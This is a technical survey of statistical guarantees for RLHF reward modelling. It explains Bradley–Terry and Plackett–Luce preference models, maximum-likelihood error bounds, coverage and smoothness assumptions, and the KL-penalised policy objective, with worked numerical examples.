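# Theoretical guarantees for reward-model-based RLHF, with one labeler and with several

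## The learning problem and how to read a guarantee

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, and a scoring function learned from their comparisons assigns each response a number. Developers then train the model to produce responses with high scores. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. It became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

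RLHF theory is about how good the resulting model can be, given a limited number of comparisons from people whose choices are partly random. Its results are theorems that hold under stated assumptions about how people choose, which responses they saw and what their preferences look like, and these assumptions matter as much as the conclusions.

### From comparisons to a policy

A policy gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. RLHF starts from a reference policy, usually a language model already trained on human-written answers to follow instructions. The next three steps are to collect comparisons, fit a reward model, and train the policy.

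The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. The team hired about 40 contractors as labelers. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team used these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, scoring responses with the reward model and collecting no further human labels. Developers can repeat the cycle with comparisons of the new policy's responses, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that existed before the reinforcement learning began.

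Most of the theory treats RLHF as a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning problem. In each round the learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the entire response) and receives one reward. An alternative is to treat every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action in a longer decision process. *Back to Basics* (2024) points out that adding a token to a text leads to the next state with certainty, so there is nothing to learn about how the environment reacts. The problem therefore reduces to a single choice per prompt.

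This simplification has drawbacks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that one reward for a whole response is sparse feedback, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for rewards on individual tokens because a policy over whole sentences ignores how language models produce text. The bandit view is still the natural one for studying how many comparisons suffice, since labelers compare complete responses. It fits less well when a response changes what the user asks next.

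### How rewards become choices

Theory needs a link between the reward, which nobody observes, and the choices, which are all the data there is. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes a true reward r(x, y) for each prompt and response, and sets the probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, the reward difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, 73% corresponds to odds of 73 to 27, or about 2.7, whose natural logarithm is about 1.

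The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which gives a rough sense of scale for reward differences. If every pair of responses had the same reward difference and labelers chose independently, a difference of about 1.6 would produce that rate. Each labeler would pick the better response 84% of the time, and two labelers would agree, rightly or wrongly, in 73% of cases. In real data the difference varies, since some pairs have an obvious winner and others are nearly tied.

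The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of more than two responses, and is identical to it for two. The labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks from the remaining responses by the same rule until all are ranked. With three responses of reward 2, 1 and 0, the top one comes first with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 67%. The middle one then beats the last with probability 73%, so the correct ranking appears 49% of the time.

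Fitting the reward model means searching for the reward that best explains the recorded choices. For n comparisons, with y_w the response that won and y_l the one that lost, the log-likelihood of a candidate reward is

Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, y_w,ᵢ) − r(xᵢ, y_l,ᵢ)),

and the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the candidate that makes this sum largest. A candidate that puts the difference at 1 contributes −0.31 to the sum when the labeler agrees with it and −1.31 when the labeler does not. Suppose labelers compare the same two responses 100 times and the first wins 73 times. The MLE of the difference is then log(73/27), or 0.99. If the first wins all 100 times, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows and no finite estimate exists. This is one reason why theorems limit the size of the rewards in advance.

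To prove anything about unseen prompts and responses, the theory also needs a form for the reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, the paper on which much later work builds, use a linear one:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, the features of the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d weights to estimate. In a language model, the features can be the activations just before the output layer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the number of these activations as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. They observe that fitting a reward of this form is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. Statisticians have studied logistic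 regression for decades.

The linear form is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can come from a large neural network. But the theory assumes the features stay fixed, whereas InstructGPT continued to train them along with the weights, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) warns that the usual error bounds do not automatically apply to networks trained this way.

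### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so rewards of 2 and 1 for two responses to a prompt predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101. More generally, adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Even with unlimited comparisons, then, comparing responses to the same prompt determines the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt.

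*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two rewards that differ by such an f(x) also lead to the same best policy, so the ambiguity is harmless when the goal is to find that policy. The learner chooses among responses to the same prompt, and adding the same amount to all their rewards doesn't change which is best. Practitioners set the constant by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that human-written answers scored 0 on average, and Zhu and colleagues require the weights in θ to sum to 0.

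The constant does matter in other settings. A rule such as "average safety reward must be at least 5" has no meaning until someone fixes what 0 stands for. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that adding a constant to the reward at every step can also change which policy is best in tasks where the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts, even though the modelled preferences stay the same. A positive constant, for example, favours longer episodes. The single-round formulation rules out this effect of episode length.

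Comparisons do reveal the size of reward differences, but only because choices are random. A labeler who always picked the better response would pick it whether it was slightly or vastly better, so the data would show only the order of the responses. Under Bradley–Terry, labelers pick the worse response more often when the difference is small, so the frequency of these reversals measures the difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise and shows that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the randomness. The result also depends on knowing how random the labelers are. The formula above sets the choice sharpness η, a factor that multiplies reward differences inside σ, to 1. If η were unknown, doubling it and halving all rewards would predict identical choices.

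### The penalised objective and its solution

In the last step the policy trains to score well on the fitted reward model. Training on the score alone invites trouble, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those the labelers compared. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy π_ref:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

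The average is over prompts and over responses drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π gives. It is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

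where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β. The derivation that Rafailov and colleagues give is short. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not involve π, and the second is never positive and reaches 0 only when π equals π*.

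Suppose a prompt has two responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. At β = 1, the weight of B grows by a factor of e, and its probability rises from 10% to 23%. At β = 0.25 it rises to 86%, and at β = 0.1 to 99.96%. A smaller β amplifies errors in the reward in the same way. Overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1. A response with probability 0 under the reference policy stays at 0 whatever its reward.

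Many theorems assume that training reaches this solution exactly. A computer can evaluate the formula directly for a few candidate responses, but for free text Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so developers approach the solution by gradient steps instead. Several papers write 1/η or 1/β for the weight called β here, so a large η or β in those papers means a weak penalty.

### Reading a guarantee

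Most theorems bound the suboptimality gap, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned policy, both measured by the true reward. Value can include the KL penalty or leave it out, and the difference is large. In the example above at β = 1, the policy that gives B 23% of the time is optimal for the penalised objective, so its gap is 0. By reward alone, the best policy always gives B, and the same policy has a gap of 0.77. Zhu and colleagues bound the gap without the penalty, while *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap with it, so their bounds are not directly comparable.

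A typical result, which Zhu and colleagues prove for a cautious variant of RLHF under assumptions about the data, has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The probability refers to the randomness in the data. If the whole dataset were collected many times, with fresh prompts, responses and labelers' choices, the learned policy would be within the bound in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions. In the rest, it could be arbitrarily bad. The guarantee applies to every true reward that meets the assumptions, but it doesn't give the probability that the assumptions hold.

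Such a bound can be made much more certain with little change in its size. With d = 4,096 features, lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises the bound by about 0.1%. Halving the gap, however, takes four times as many comparisons. If C were 1, a gap of 0.1 would need about 410,000 comparisons and a gap of 0.05 about 1.6 million. But C is rarely 1. It depends on the range of the rewards and the quality of the data, and many papers do not state it in full, so these results describe how the gap shrinks with more data but seldom predict its size for a given dataset.

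The same result can also be stated as a sample complexity, the number of comparisons that suffices for a gap of at most ε. A gap that shrinks like 1/√n corresponds to a sample complexity of order 1/ε², and a gap that shrinks like 1/n corresponds to one of order 1/ε.

All of these are upper bounds, meaning that one particular method does at least this well on every problem that meets the assumptions. A lower bound means that for any method, there is some problem meeting the assumptions on which its gap is at least a certain size. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to √(d/n) for problems whose data represent the best policy adequately. Their upper bound shrinks at the same rate, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. A lower bound concerns the hardest problem in the class, though, and a given dataset may be much easier.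 A counterexample to a single method is different from a lower bound, because another method may still succeed.

Regret bounds apply to online learning, where the learner collects new comparisons as it learns. Regret is the sum of the gaps over T rounds, so every poor policy used along the way adds to it. If regret grows like √T, after 10,000 rounds the total is on the order of 100 and the average gap is 0.01. If it grows like log T, the total is about 9 and the average is below 0.001.

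A regret bound that grows slowly with T can still be too large to be useful if its constant factor is large. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) studies a learner that observes noisy rewards directly, and proves that the learner's penalised regret grows no faster than a power of log T, with a factor of (1/β) · e^(2/β) in front. That factor is about 7 at β = 1 and nearly 5 billion at β = 0.1. Since the loss in any one round is at most a small constant, the bound at β = 0.1 is uninformative until T is well into the billions.

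### The assumptions behind the theorems

Five assumptions recur in this literature, and one is the choice model. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) call Bradley–Terry correctly specified when real preference probabilities equal σ of the difference in reward, for some reward function. They note that other increasing functions could replace σ, each of which models human error differently.

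Realizability is the assumption that the true reward belongs to the class the learner searches, for instance that some θ reproduces it exactly from the given features. A good fit to the data does not show that this assumption holds. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves a gap of order 1/√n for the full procedure with linear rewards. It warns that people could underestimate alignment errors if they apply such results in safety-critical settings without allowing for a wrong model.

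Smoothness conditions limit how fast choice probabilities or rewards change. They matter because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. For example, reward differences of 5 and 6 give preference probabilities of 99.3% and 99.8%, which take many comparisons to tell apart.

Coverage concerns the responses in the dataset. If the two responses in every compared pair had the same length, no number of comparisons would show how much labelers care about length, and switching to a policy that writes longer responses would be a guess. A response that appears once in a million comparisons is hardly covered, so it is not enough for every response to have some chance of appearing. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes a strong version of coverage, in which no candidate policy puts much weight on responses that the reference policy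 rarely gives.

The last assumption, made throughout the discussion above, is that all labelers share a single true reward. Disagreements between labelers are then due to chance, which Bradley–Terry predicts when two responses have similar rewards. Halpern and colleagues object that this makes labelers interchangeable and treats conflicting values as noise around a common truth. When labelers want different things, there may be no true reward to recover, and the best policy used to define the gap is undefined until someone decides how to weigh one labeler's wishes against another's.

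## How accurately a reward can be estimated from comparisons

With a linear reward, fitting the reward model is logistic regression, and statisticians bounded the error of such fits well before RLHF. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds for the case in which every item has its own score. The bounds depend on which pairs people compare. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues extended the upper bound to rewards computed from features, the form needed for language models.

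### The 2023 bound

The true reward is θ* · φ(x, y). No feature vector is longer than L, and θ* is no longer than B. The learner knows B and takes as its estimate θ̂ the MLE among weight vectors that respect this limit. Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues states that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ).

C is a fixed constant, and γ is a lower limit on how informative a comparison can be. Σ is the data covariance, the average of the matrices zᵢzᵢᵀ over all n comparisons. Here zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, y₁) − φ(xᵢ, y₂) is the feature difference for the i-th compared pair.

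The norm on the left has a simple meaning. Write Δ for the error θ̂ − θ*. With λ = 0,

‖Δ‖²_Σ = average over i of (Δ · zᵢ)²,

and Δ · zᵢ is the error in the estimated reward difference of the i-th pair. The lemma therefore bounds the root-mean-square error of the reward differences on the pairs that labelers compared. It takes those pairs as given, so the probability 1 − δ refers only to the randomness in the labelers' choices.

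### Errors in directions that nobody compared

Suppose two of the features measure length and politeness. Of 1,000 compared pairs, 990 differ only by one unit of length, and the other 10 differ only by one unit of politeness. The covariance then has an entry of 0.99 for length and 0.01 for politeness. If the lemma gives a bound of 0.1, the weight on length is off by at most 0.1/√0.99, or about 0.1, but the weight on politeness may be off by 0.1/√0.01, or 1. With no politeness comparisons, the politeness entry would be 0, and an error of any size in that weight would leave the norm unchanged. A reward model can therefore be accurate on its own data but inaccurate for a policy that favours responses unlike those in the data.

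Adding λI to the covariance gives every direction a little weight, including such empty ones. The λB² on the right accounts for what this adds to the left side, since two vectors no longer than B can't be more than 2B apart. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root equal. In a direction that no comparison gives information about, the lemma then limits the error to a constant times B, which is no more informative than the limit the assumptions already gave. When the comparisons determine every permitted direction, λ can be 0.

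With one prompt and a separate weight for each response, this condition can be pictured as a graph in which the responses are points and a line joins any two that labelers compared. If the graph splits into two unconnected parts, nothing links the rewards in one part to those in the other. Shared features can make up for this. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give an example with four items and two features. Labelers compare an item with features (0, 0) to one with (1, 1), and an item with (0, 1) to one with (1, 0). The first comparison reveals the sum of the two weights and the second reveals their difference, so they determine both weights even though no comparison joins the two pairs. Language models depend on shared features because labelers see only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

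### Why the estimate is close to the truth

The MLE minimises the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood divided by n. The proof relies on the loss having a gradient close to zero at θ* and curving upwards in every direction the comparisons cover.

The gradient at θ* is small because it is an average of n independent terms, one per pair, each with mean 0. Let p be the true probability that the first response of a pair wins, and let the outcome be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The pair's term is its feature difference times (outcome − p). Since outcome − p has mean 0 and never exceeds 1 in size, the average shrinks like 1/√n. In the norm that matches the covariance, the squared length of the gradient is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, where the d appears because each of the d directions adds noise.

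Each pair contributes curvature p(1 − p), where p depends on the weights at which the loss is evaluated. If p(1 − p) is at least γ for all permitted weights, then the loss at θ* + Δ exceeds its linear approximation at θ* by at least a constant times γ‖Δ‖².

Now combine the two. The loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*, so the downward slope from θ* towards θ̂ must make up for the curvature. Up to constants, this means that γ‖Δ‖² is at most the length of the gradient times ‖Δ‖. Dividing by γ‖Δ‖ gives

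‖Δ‖ ≤ constant · (1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

which is the lemma with λ = 0.

### The cost of near-certain choices

p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic curve. It is 0.25 when two responses have equal rewards, 0.197 at a reward difference of 1, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. At a difference of 5 a labeler picks the worse response once in 149 comparisons, and at 10 once in about 22,000. The learner can tell a large difference from a larger one only by how often these reversals occur. If labelers compare a pair with a difference of 5 a hundred times, there is a 51% chance that no reversal occurs, and the likelihood is then highest at the largest difference the learner allows.

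Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, note that the error in an estimated reward difference is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by the slope of the curve that maps reward differences to probabilities. If two responses are tied, an error of half a percentage point in the probability shifts the estimated difference by 0.02. If the true difference is 5, the same error can put the estimate anywhere from 4.4 to 6.4. As an example of large differences, they point to questions with a single correct answer, where one response beats another almost every time.

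Zhu and colleagues account for this through γ, which the lemma gives as

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)).

This is the slope at a reward difference of LB. For a fixed accuracy, the required number of comparisons is proportional to 1/γ². But the lemma's proof uses 2LB instead of LB, and the two versions differ greatly.

| LB | 1/γ² with exponent LB (lemma) | 1/γ² with exponent 2LB (proof) |
|---|---|---|
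| 1 | 26 | 91 |
| 5 | 23,000 | 485 million |
| 10 | 485 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The safe exponent is 2LB. Under the stated assumptions, a reward lies between −LB and LB, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB, and the curvature argument has to cover that case. The paper's theorems on splitting rankings into pairs and on nonlinear rewards also use 2LB. The smaller exponent would follow from the same proof if L bounded the length of feature differences instead of the length of features.

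With the safe exponent, the guarantee adds nothing to the assumptions for many realistic sample sizes. For example, when d = 4,096, δ = 5%, C = 1 and LB = 5, the true and estimated reward differences for any pair both lie between −10 and 10, so the assumptions alone limit the error to 20. The lemma gives a tighter limit only after about 5 billion comparisons.

Part of this growth comes from the proof. When one response is almost certain to be chosen, the loss is flatter, but the choice also varies less. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing that response. The proof uses only the fact that a choice differs from its expected value by at most 1. Classical large-sample theory also uses the variance, and gives a squared error of order d/(γn) instead of d/(γ²n). With the exponent 2LB and LB = 5, 1/γ is about 22,000, close to the lemma's figure of 23,000. The printed lemma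 therefore does hold in large samples, but for a reason that its proof does not use. The growth is still exponential. Learning a reward difference of 5 as precisely as a difference of 1 takes about 30 times as many comparisons of that pair, and a difference of 10 takes about 4,300 times as many.

Some papers avoid the problem by assuming small rewards. Wu and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no difference exceeds 1, the slope stays above 0.196 and 1/γ² is at most 26. (Their lemma has a factor of 2e, or 5.4, because one step divides a squared error by the slope only once.) At a choice sharpness of 1, this is a strong assumption. It implies that a labeler prefers any response to another at most 73% of the time, and that two labelers choosing independently agree at most 61% of the time, whereas the InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time.

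Choosing better pairs to compare also helps. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 5 and 6. Labelers who compare them directly will prefer the better one 73% of the time. If labelers instead compare each with a poor response of reward 0, they need about 220 times as many comparisons to estimate the difference between the two good responses equally well. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against always drawing the second response from a weak policy. Their online method avoids the exponential factor by periodically replacing the policy that supplies the second response.

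### Rankings of several responses

There are two ways to fit a reward to rankings of K responses. One maximises the full likelihood under the Plackett–Luce model, in which labelers pick a first choice, then a second from the remaining responses, and so on. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model as if the pairs were independent comparisons.

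Pairs from the same ranking are not independent. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, A must also be above C, yet splitting the ranking into pairs counts that as a third piece of evidence. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) calls this practice "full breaking" and describes it as fitting a misspecified model that omits the dependence between the pairs.

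Splitting rankings into pairs still converges to the true reward. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that A ranks above B depends only on the rewards of A and B, whatever else is on the list, and it equals the Bradley–Terry probability. With unlimited data, the loss becomes a sum over pairs. Each pair's term is smallest when the predicted probability equals the true one, and θ* achieves this for every pair. The dependence between pairs makes the estimate vary more but doesn't change what it converges to.

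Zhu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error of both methods, with n now counting rankings and the covariance averaged over all pairs within them. The bound for splitting is smaller. The bound for the full likelihood multiplies d by an extra factor of K⁴, which is 6,561 for nine responses, and its γ is e^(−4LB). The paper attributes the worse dependence on K to a loose analysis. Comparing upper bounds does not show which method is more accurate.

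In large samples, maximising the full likelihood is instead more accurate than splitting each ranking into pairs, because the MLE of the correct model has the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can reach, and splitting maximises something other than the true likelihood. If all responses have equal rewards, a ranking of four contains six pairs but is worth only 3.8 independent comparisons under the full likelihood and 3.6 under splitting. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs and is worth 12.3 comparisons under the full likelihood and 10.8 under splitting. Splitting therefore loses 6% of the information with four responses and 12% with nine. Treating the 36 pairs as independent comparisons after splitting would be a more serious mistake, because it overstates the amount of data more than threefold.

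Simulations by Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this. They drew three-dimensional features and weights at random and generated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine responses. Both estimates approached the true weights as the number of rankings grew. The full-likelihood estimate had the smaller error, by a wider margin for nine responses than for four.

The full likelihood assumes more about labelers than splitting rankings into pairs does. A labeler might rank from the bottom up, repeatedly discarding one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to e^(−reward). Every pair still follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same rewards, so splitting still converges to the truth. But the rankings as a whole no longer follow Plackett–Luce, so the full likelihood can converge to the wrong rewards. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the best response comes first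 70% of the time, compared with 67% under Plackett–Luce. The full likelihood is only modestly more efficient for short lists, so a developer who doubts that labelers rank from the top down has some reason to prefer splitting.

### What later work tightened

The 2023 lemma requires the learner to choose the limit B in advance. When the data contain no reversals, the size of the estimate depends more on B than on the data. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, had already studied when a finite estimate exists without such a limit, for the case of one score per item and winning probabilities close to 0 or 1.

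Li and Xu study rewards that are linear in features. Let R be the largest odds in any compared pair, which is 148 for a reward difference of 5. They prove that with high probability the MLE exists and is unique, even when the search is unbounded, once n exceeds a constant times R³ · μ · d^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. Here μ measures how unevenly the comparisons cover the feature directions, and is 1 when the coverage is perfectly even. R depends only on the pairs that labelers compared, whereas LB must be large enough for every possible response. The n this result requires still grows exponentially with the reward difference, and R³ is already 3.3 million at a difference of 5.

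Li and Xu also sharpen the bound on the plain distance between θ̂ and θ*. Converting a bound like that of Zhu and colleagues to plain distance treats all d directions as if they were as poorly covered as the worst one. Suppose 4,095 directions are equally well covered and one has a hundredth as much information as each of the others. The converted bound on the squared error is then proportional to 4,096 × 100, or 409,600. Adding up the directions separately gives 4,095 + 100, or 4,195, which is about 98 times smaller. Li and Xu show that the MLE achieves this smaller sum, up to logarithmic factors and powers of R, and prove a matching lower bound for all estimators. Their result requires a sample size that grows at a rate between d^(3/2) and d². For d = 4,096, that is between about 262,000 and 17 million comparisons, before multiplying by constants and by factors that depend on R and μ.

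Their lower bounds also show that some limit on reward differences is necessary, because without one every estimator has infinite worst-case squared error for any fixed number of comparisons. It is less clear how fast the error must grow with that limit. For expected loss in predicting labelers' choices, their upper bound is proportional to R · d/n and their lower bound to d/(R · n), again ignoring logarithms. The bounds differ by a factor of R², which is about 22,000 when the largest reward difference is 5.

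## Smoothness: what is assumed about choices and rewards

Papers on RLHF use "smooth" for three different assumptions. The first is about the link, the curve that turns a reward difference into a choice probability. The second is about how the reward changes as training adjusts the reward model's parameters, and the third is about how the reward changes between similar prompts or responses. These assumptions are independent. For example, a linear reward is smooth in its parameters even if its features differ greatly between two nearly identical texts.

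### Smoothness of the link

Proofs usually need two limits on the slope of the link. An upper limit, called a Lipschitz condition, ensures that a small error in the reward causes only a small error in the predicted choices. The logistic curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so an error of 0.1 in a reward difference shifts the predicted probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. A lower limit lets the learner infer reward differences from choice frequencies. The logistic curve's slope has a positive lower limit only if rewards are bounded, because the curve flattens as choices become nearly certain. Learning reward differences from such choices therefore takes much more data.

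Many links meet both conditions. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, allow any symmetric link whose log choice probability is concave. This covers the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution, and some models that allow ties. But the learner must know which link is correct.

The choice of link can change which policy looks best. Suppose labelers prefer A to the usual response 99% of the time, and prefer the usual response to B 73% of the time. The reward gained by switching to A is then 4.6 times the reward lost by switching to B under the logistic link, 3.8 times under Thurstone, and 2.1 times under a linear link. A policy that gives A a quarter of the time and B otherwise therefore has a higher average reward than the usual response under the first two links, but a lower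 one under the linear link.

### Smoothness in the parameters

In a neural network, the effect of changing one parameter depends on the values of the others. Zhu and colleagues extend their linear result to this case in an appendix. For every parameter vector no longer than B, they assume that the reward is at most b₀ in size, its gradient at most b₁ and its matrix of second derivatives at most b₂. For a linear reward, b₂ is 0. Zhu and colleagues then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

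‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + (λ + b₂/γ + b₁b₂B) · B² ).

Here d is the number of parameters, γ is the slope of the link at a reward difference of 2b₀, and Σ is built from differences between gradients instead of features.

The terms with b₂ do not shrink as n grows. If b₀, b₁, b₂, B and C all equal 1 and λ is close to 0, the bound never falls below 3.2, while the assumptions alone keep the error below 4. Lowering b₂ to 0.01 lowers this floor to 0.32. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove the floor. They also show that the true parameters still minimise the loss with unlimited data, which suggests that the floor comes from the proof and not from the MLE.

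The difficulty is the curvature of the loss. As in the linear case, each comparison contributes p(1 − p) times the squared gradient. With a nonlinear reward, it also contributes the second derivative of the reward difference, multiplied by the gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. At θ*, these gaps average to zero as data accumulate. But the proof uses the curvature at points between θ* and θ̂, and θ̂ depends on the same outcomes. Zhu and colleagues therefore allow for the worst case, in which none of the gaps cancel.

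Guoxi Chen, Xing Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split this extra term in two. One part is its value at θ*, which shrinks like 1/√n. The other is the change between θ* and the nearby point, which is at most proportional to the distance between them. For large n, and with λ = 0, their bound is close to

(1/γ) · √( (d + 2√(d · log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ)) / n ),

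which goes to zero at the same rate as in the linear case. (One step of the proof drops a factor of 1/2, so the bound should be about twice as large.)

The result needs several conditions beyond those of Zhu and colleagues:

- The reward has bounded third derivatives. The constant c₁ limits each second derivative, and c₂ limits how fast each one changes.
- The comparisons are informative about every parameter. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue α of Σ is positive.
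- The number of comparisons exceeds a threshold n*.
- The ball is small. For large n, B must be below about γα^(3/2) / (4b₁ · (8γb₁b₂ + d(b₁c₁ + 2c₂))).

The theorem assumes that all candidate parameters lie in a small ball because its proof ends in a quadratic inequality, which holds if the error is either small or very large. This assumption excludes the very large errors, which the data don't rule out.

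### How far this reaches a real network

The condition on α fails for standard language models. In a transformer, the network design behind these models, attention scores depend on the product of two matrices, called queries and keys. Doubling one and halving the other leaves every reward unchanged, so no comparison gives information about that direction, and α is 0. A constant added to the network's output causes the same problem, because it cancels in every comparison.

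Even if a developer removed such redundancies, α could be positive only with at least as many comparisons as parameters, because each comparison gives information about only one direction in parameter space. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts yielded at most about 1.2 million pairs, far too few for a network with billions of parameters.

The ball is also very small. Suppose a reward model has 84 parameters, reward differences are at most 1, and b₁, b₂, c₁ and c₂ all equal 1. Since no gradient difference exceeds 2, α is at most 4/84. B must then be below about 2 millionths, so the assumptions already fix every reward to within about 4 millionths. If c₁ and c₂ are 1/84 instead, B can be about one ten-thousandth, but the theorem's formula gives an n* of at least 260 billion comparisons. The ball is no larger when measured from a pretrained model's weights, which may be a natural choice because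 fine-tuning starts there.

The theory's practical advice has more support than its numerical bound. Guoxi Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with 84 parameters for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. After 100 comparisons, it correctly predicted 73% of 10,000 preferences. Another 50 comparisons chosen at random raised this to 77%, while 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. This is one small task with synthetic preferences, but the model learned well from 150 comparisons, a number at which the theorem would guarantee nothing.

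### Smoothness in the input

A theorem can limit how the reward depends on the text instead of how it depends on parameters. The standard condition is Hölder smoothness of order s. With s = 1, the rewards of two inputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. With s = 2, the reward's slope is limited in the same way, and higher orders limit further derivatives.

Luo and colleagues assume that m numbers describe each prompt and that all prompts share one finite list of responses. They fit a neural network by maximum likelihood and divide its error into two parts. Approximation error arises when the network is too small to represent the true reward, and falls as the network grows. Stochastic error comes from having limited data, and rises with network size. Choosing the size to balance the two gives a squared error of order

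n^(−s/(m+2s)),

up to logarithmic factors. The result also requires enough comparisons between the listed responses.

The exponent depends heavily on m. With m = 10 and s = 1, halving the squared error takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. With m = 4,096, the number of features in a mid-sized language model, it takes 2^4098 times as many, a number with 1,234 digits. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) doubles the exponent with a different estimator, which also uses a second dataset. The doubled exponent matches the best possible rate for ordinary regression under Hölder smoothness, but halving the error would still take an impractical 2^2049 times as much data. If reward models learn from realistic amounts of data, the true reward must have more structure than this assumption provides, perhaps depending on only a few combinations of the inputs.

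The theorem also prescribes an unusually large network. For m = 10, s = 1 and 16,384 comparisons, Luo and colleagues' formulas give a width of 45,600 and about 43,000 layers. Their experiments, with ten inputs and the same number of training comparisons, used widths of 4 to 4,096 and 3 to 13 layers. As networks grew, the loss from choosing the wrong response fell and then rose, as the theory predicts, but many quite different sizes did almost equally well.

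Luo and colleagues get faster rates by assuming that close calls are rare, which is called a margin condition. For any small t, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a rival with probability below 1/2 + t is at most a constant times t^(a/(1−a)). At a = 1/2 this bound is proportional to t, and as a approaches 1 close calls almost disappear. For a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, they bound the suboptimality gap by a constant times the squared error to the power 1/(3 − 2a). Without the condition, the power is 1/3.

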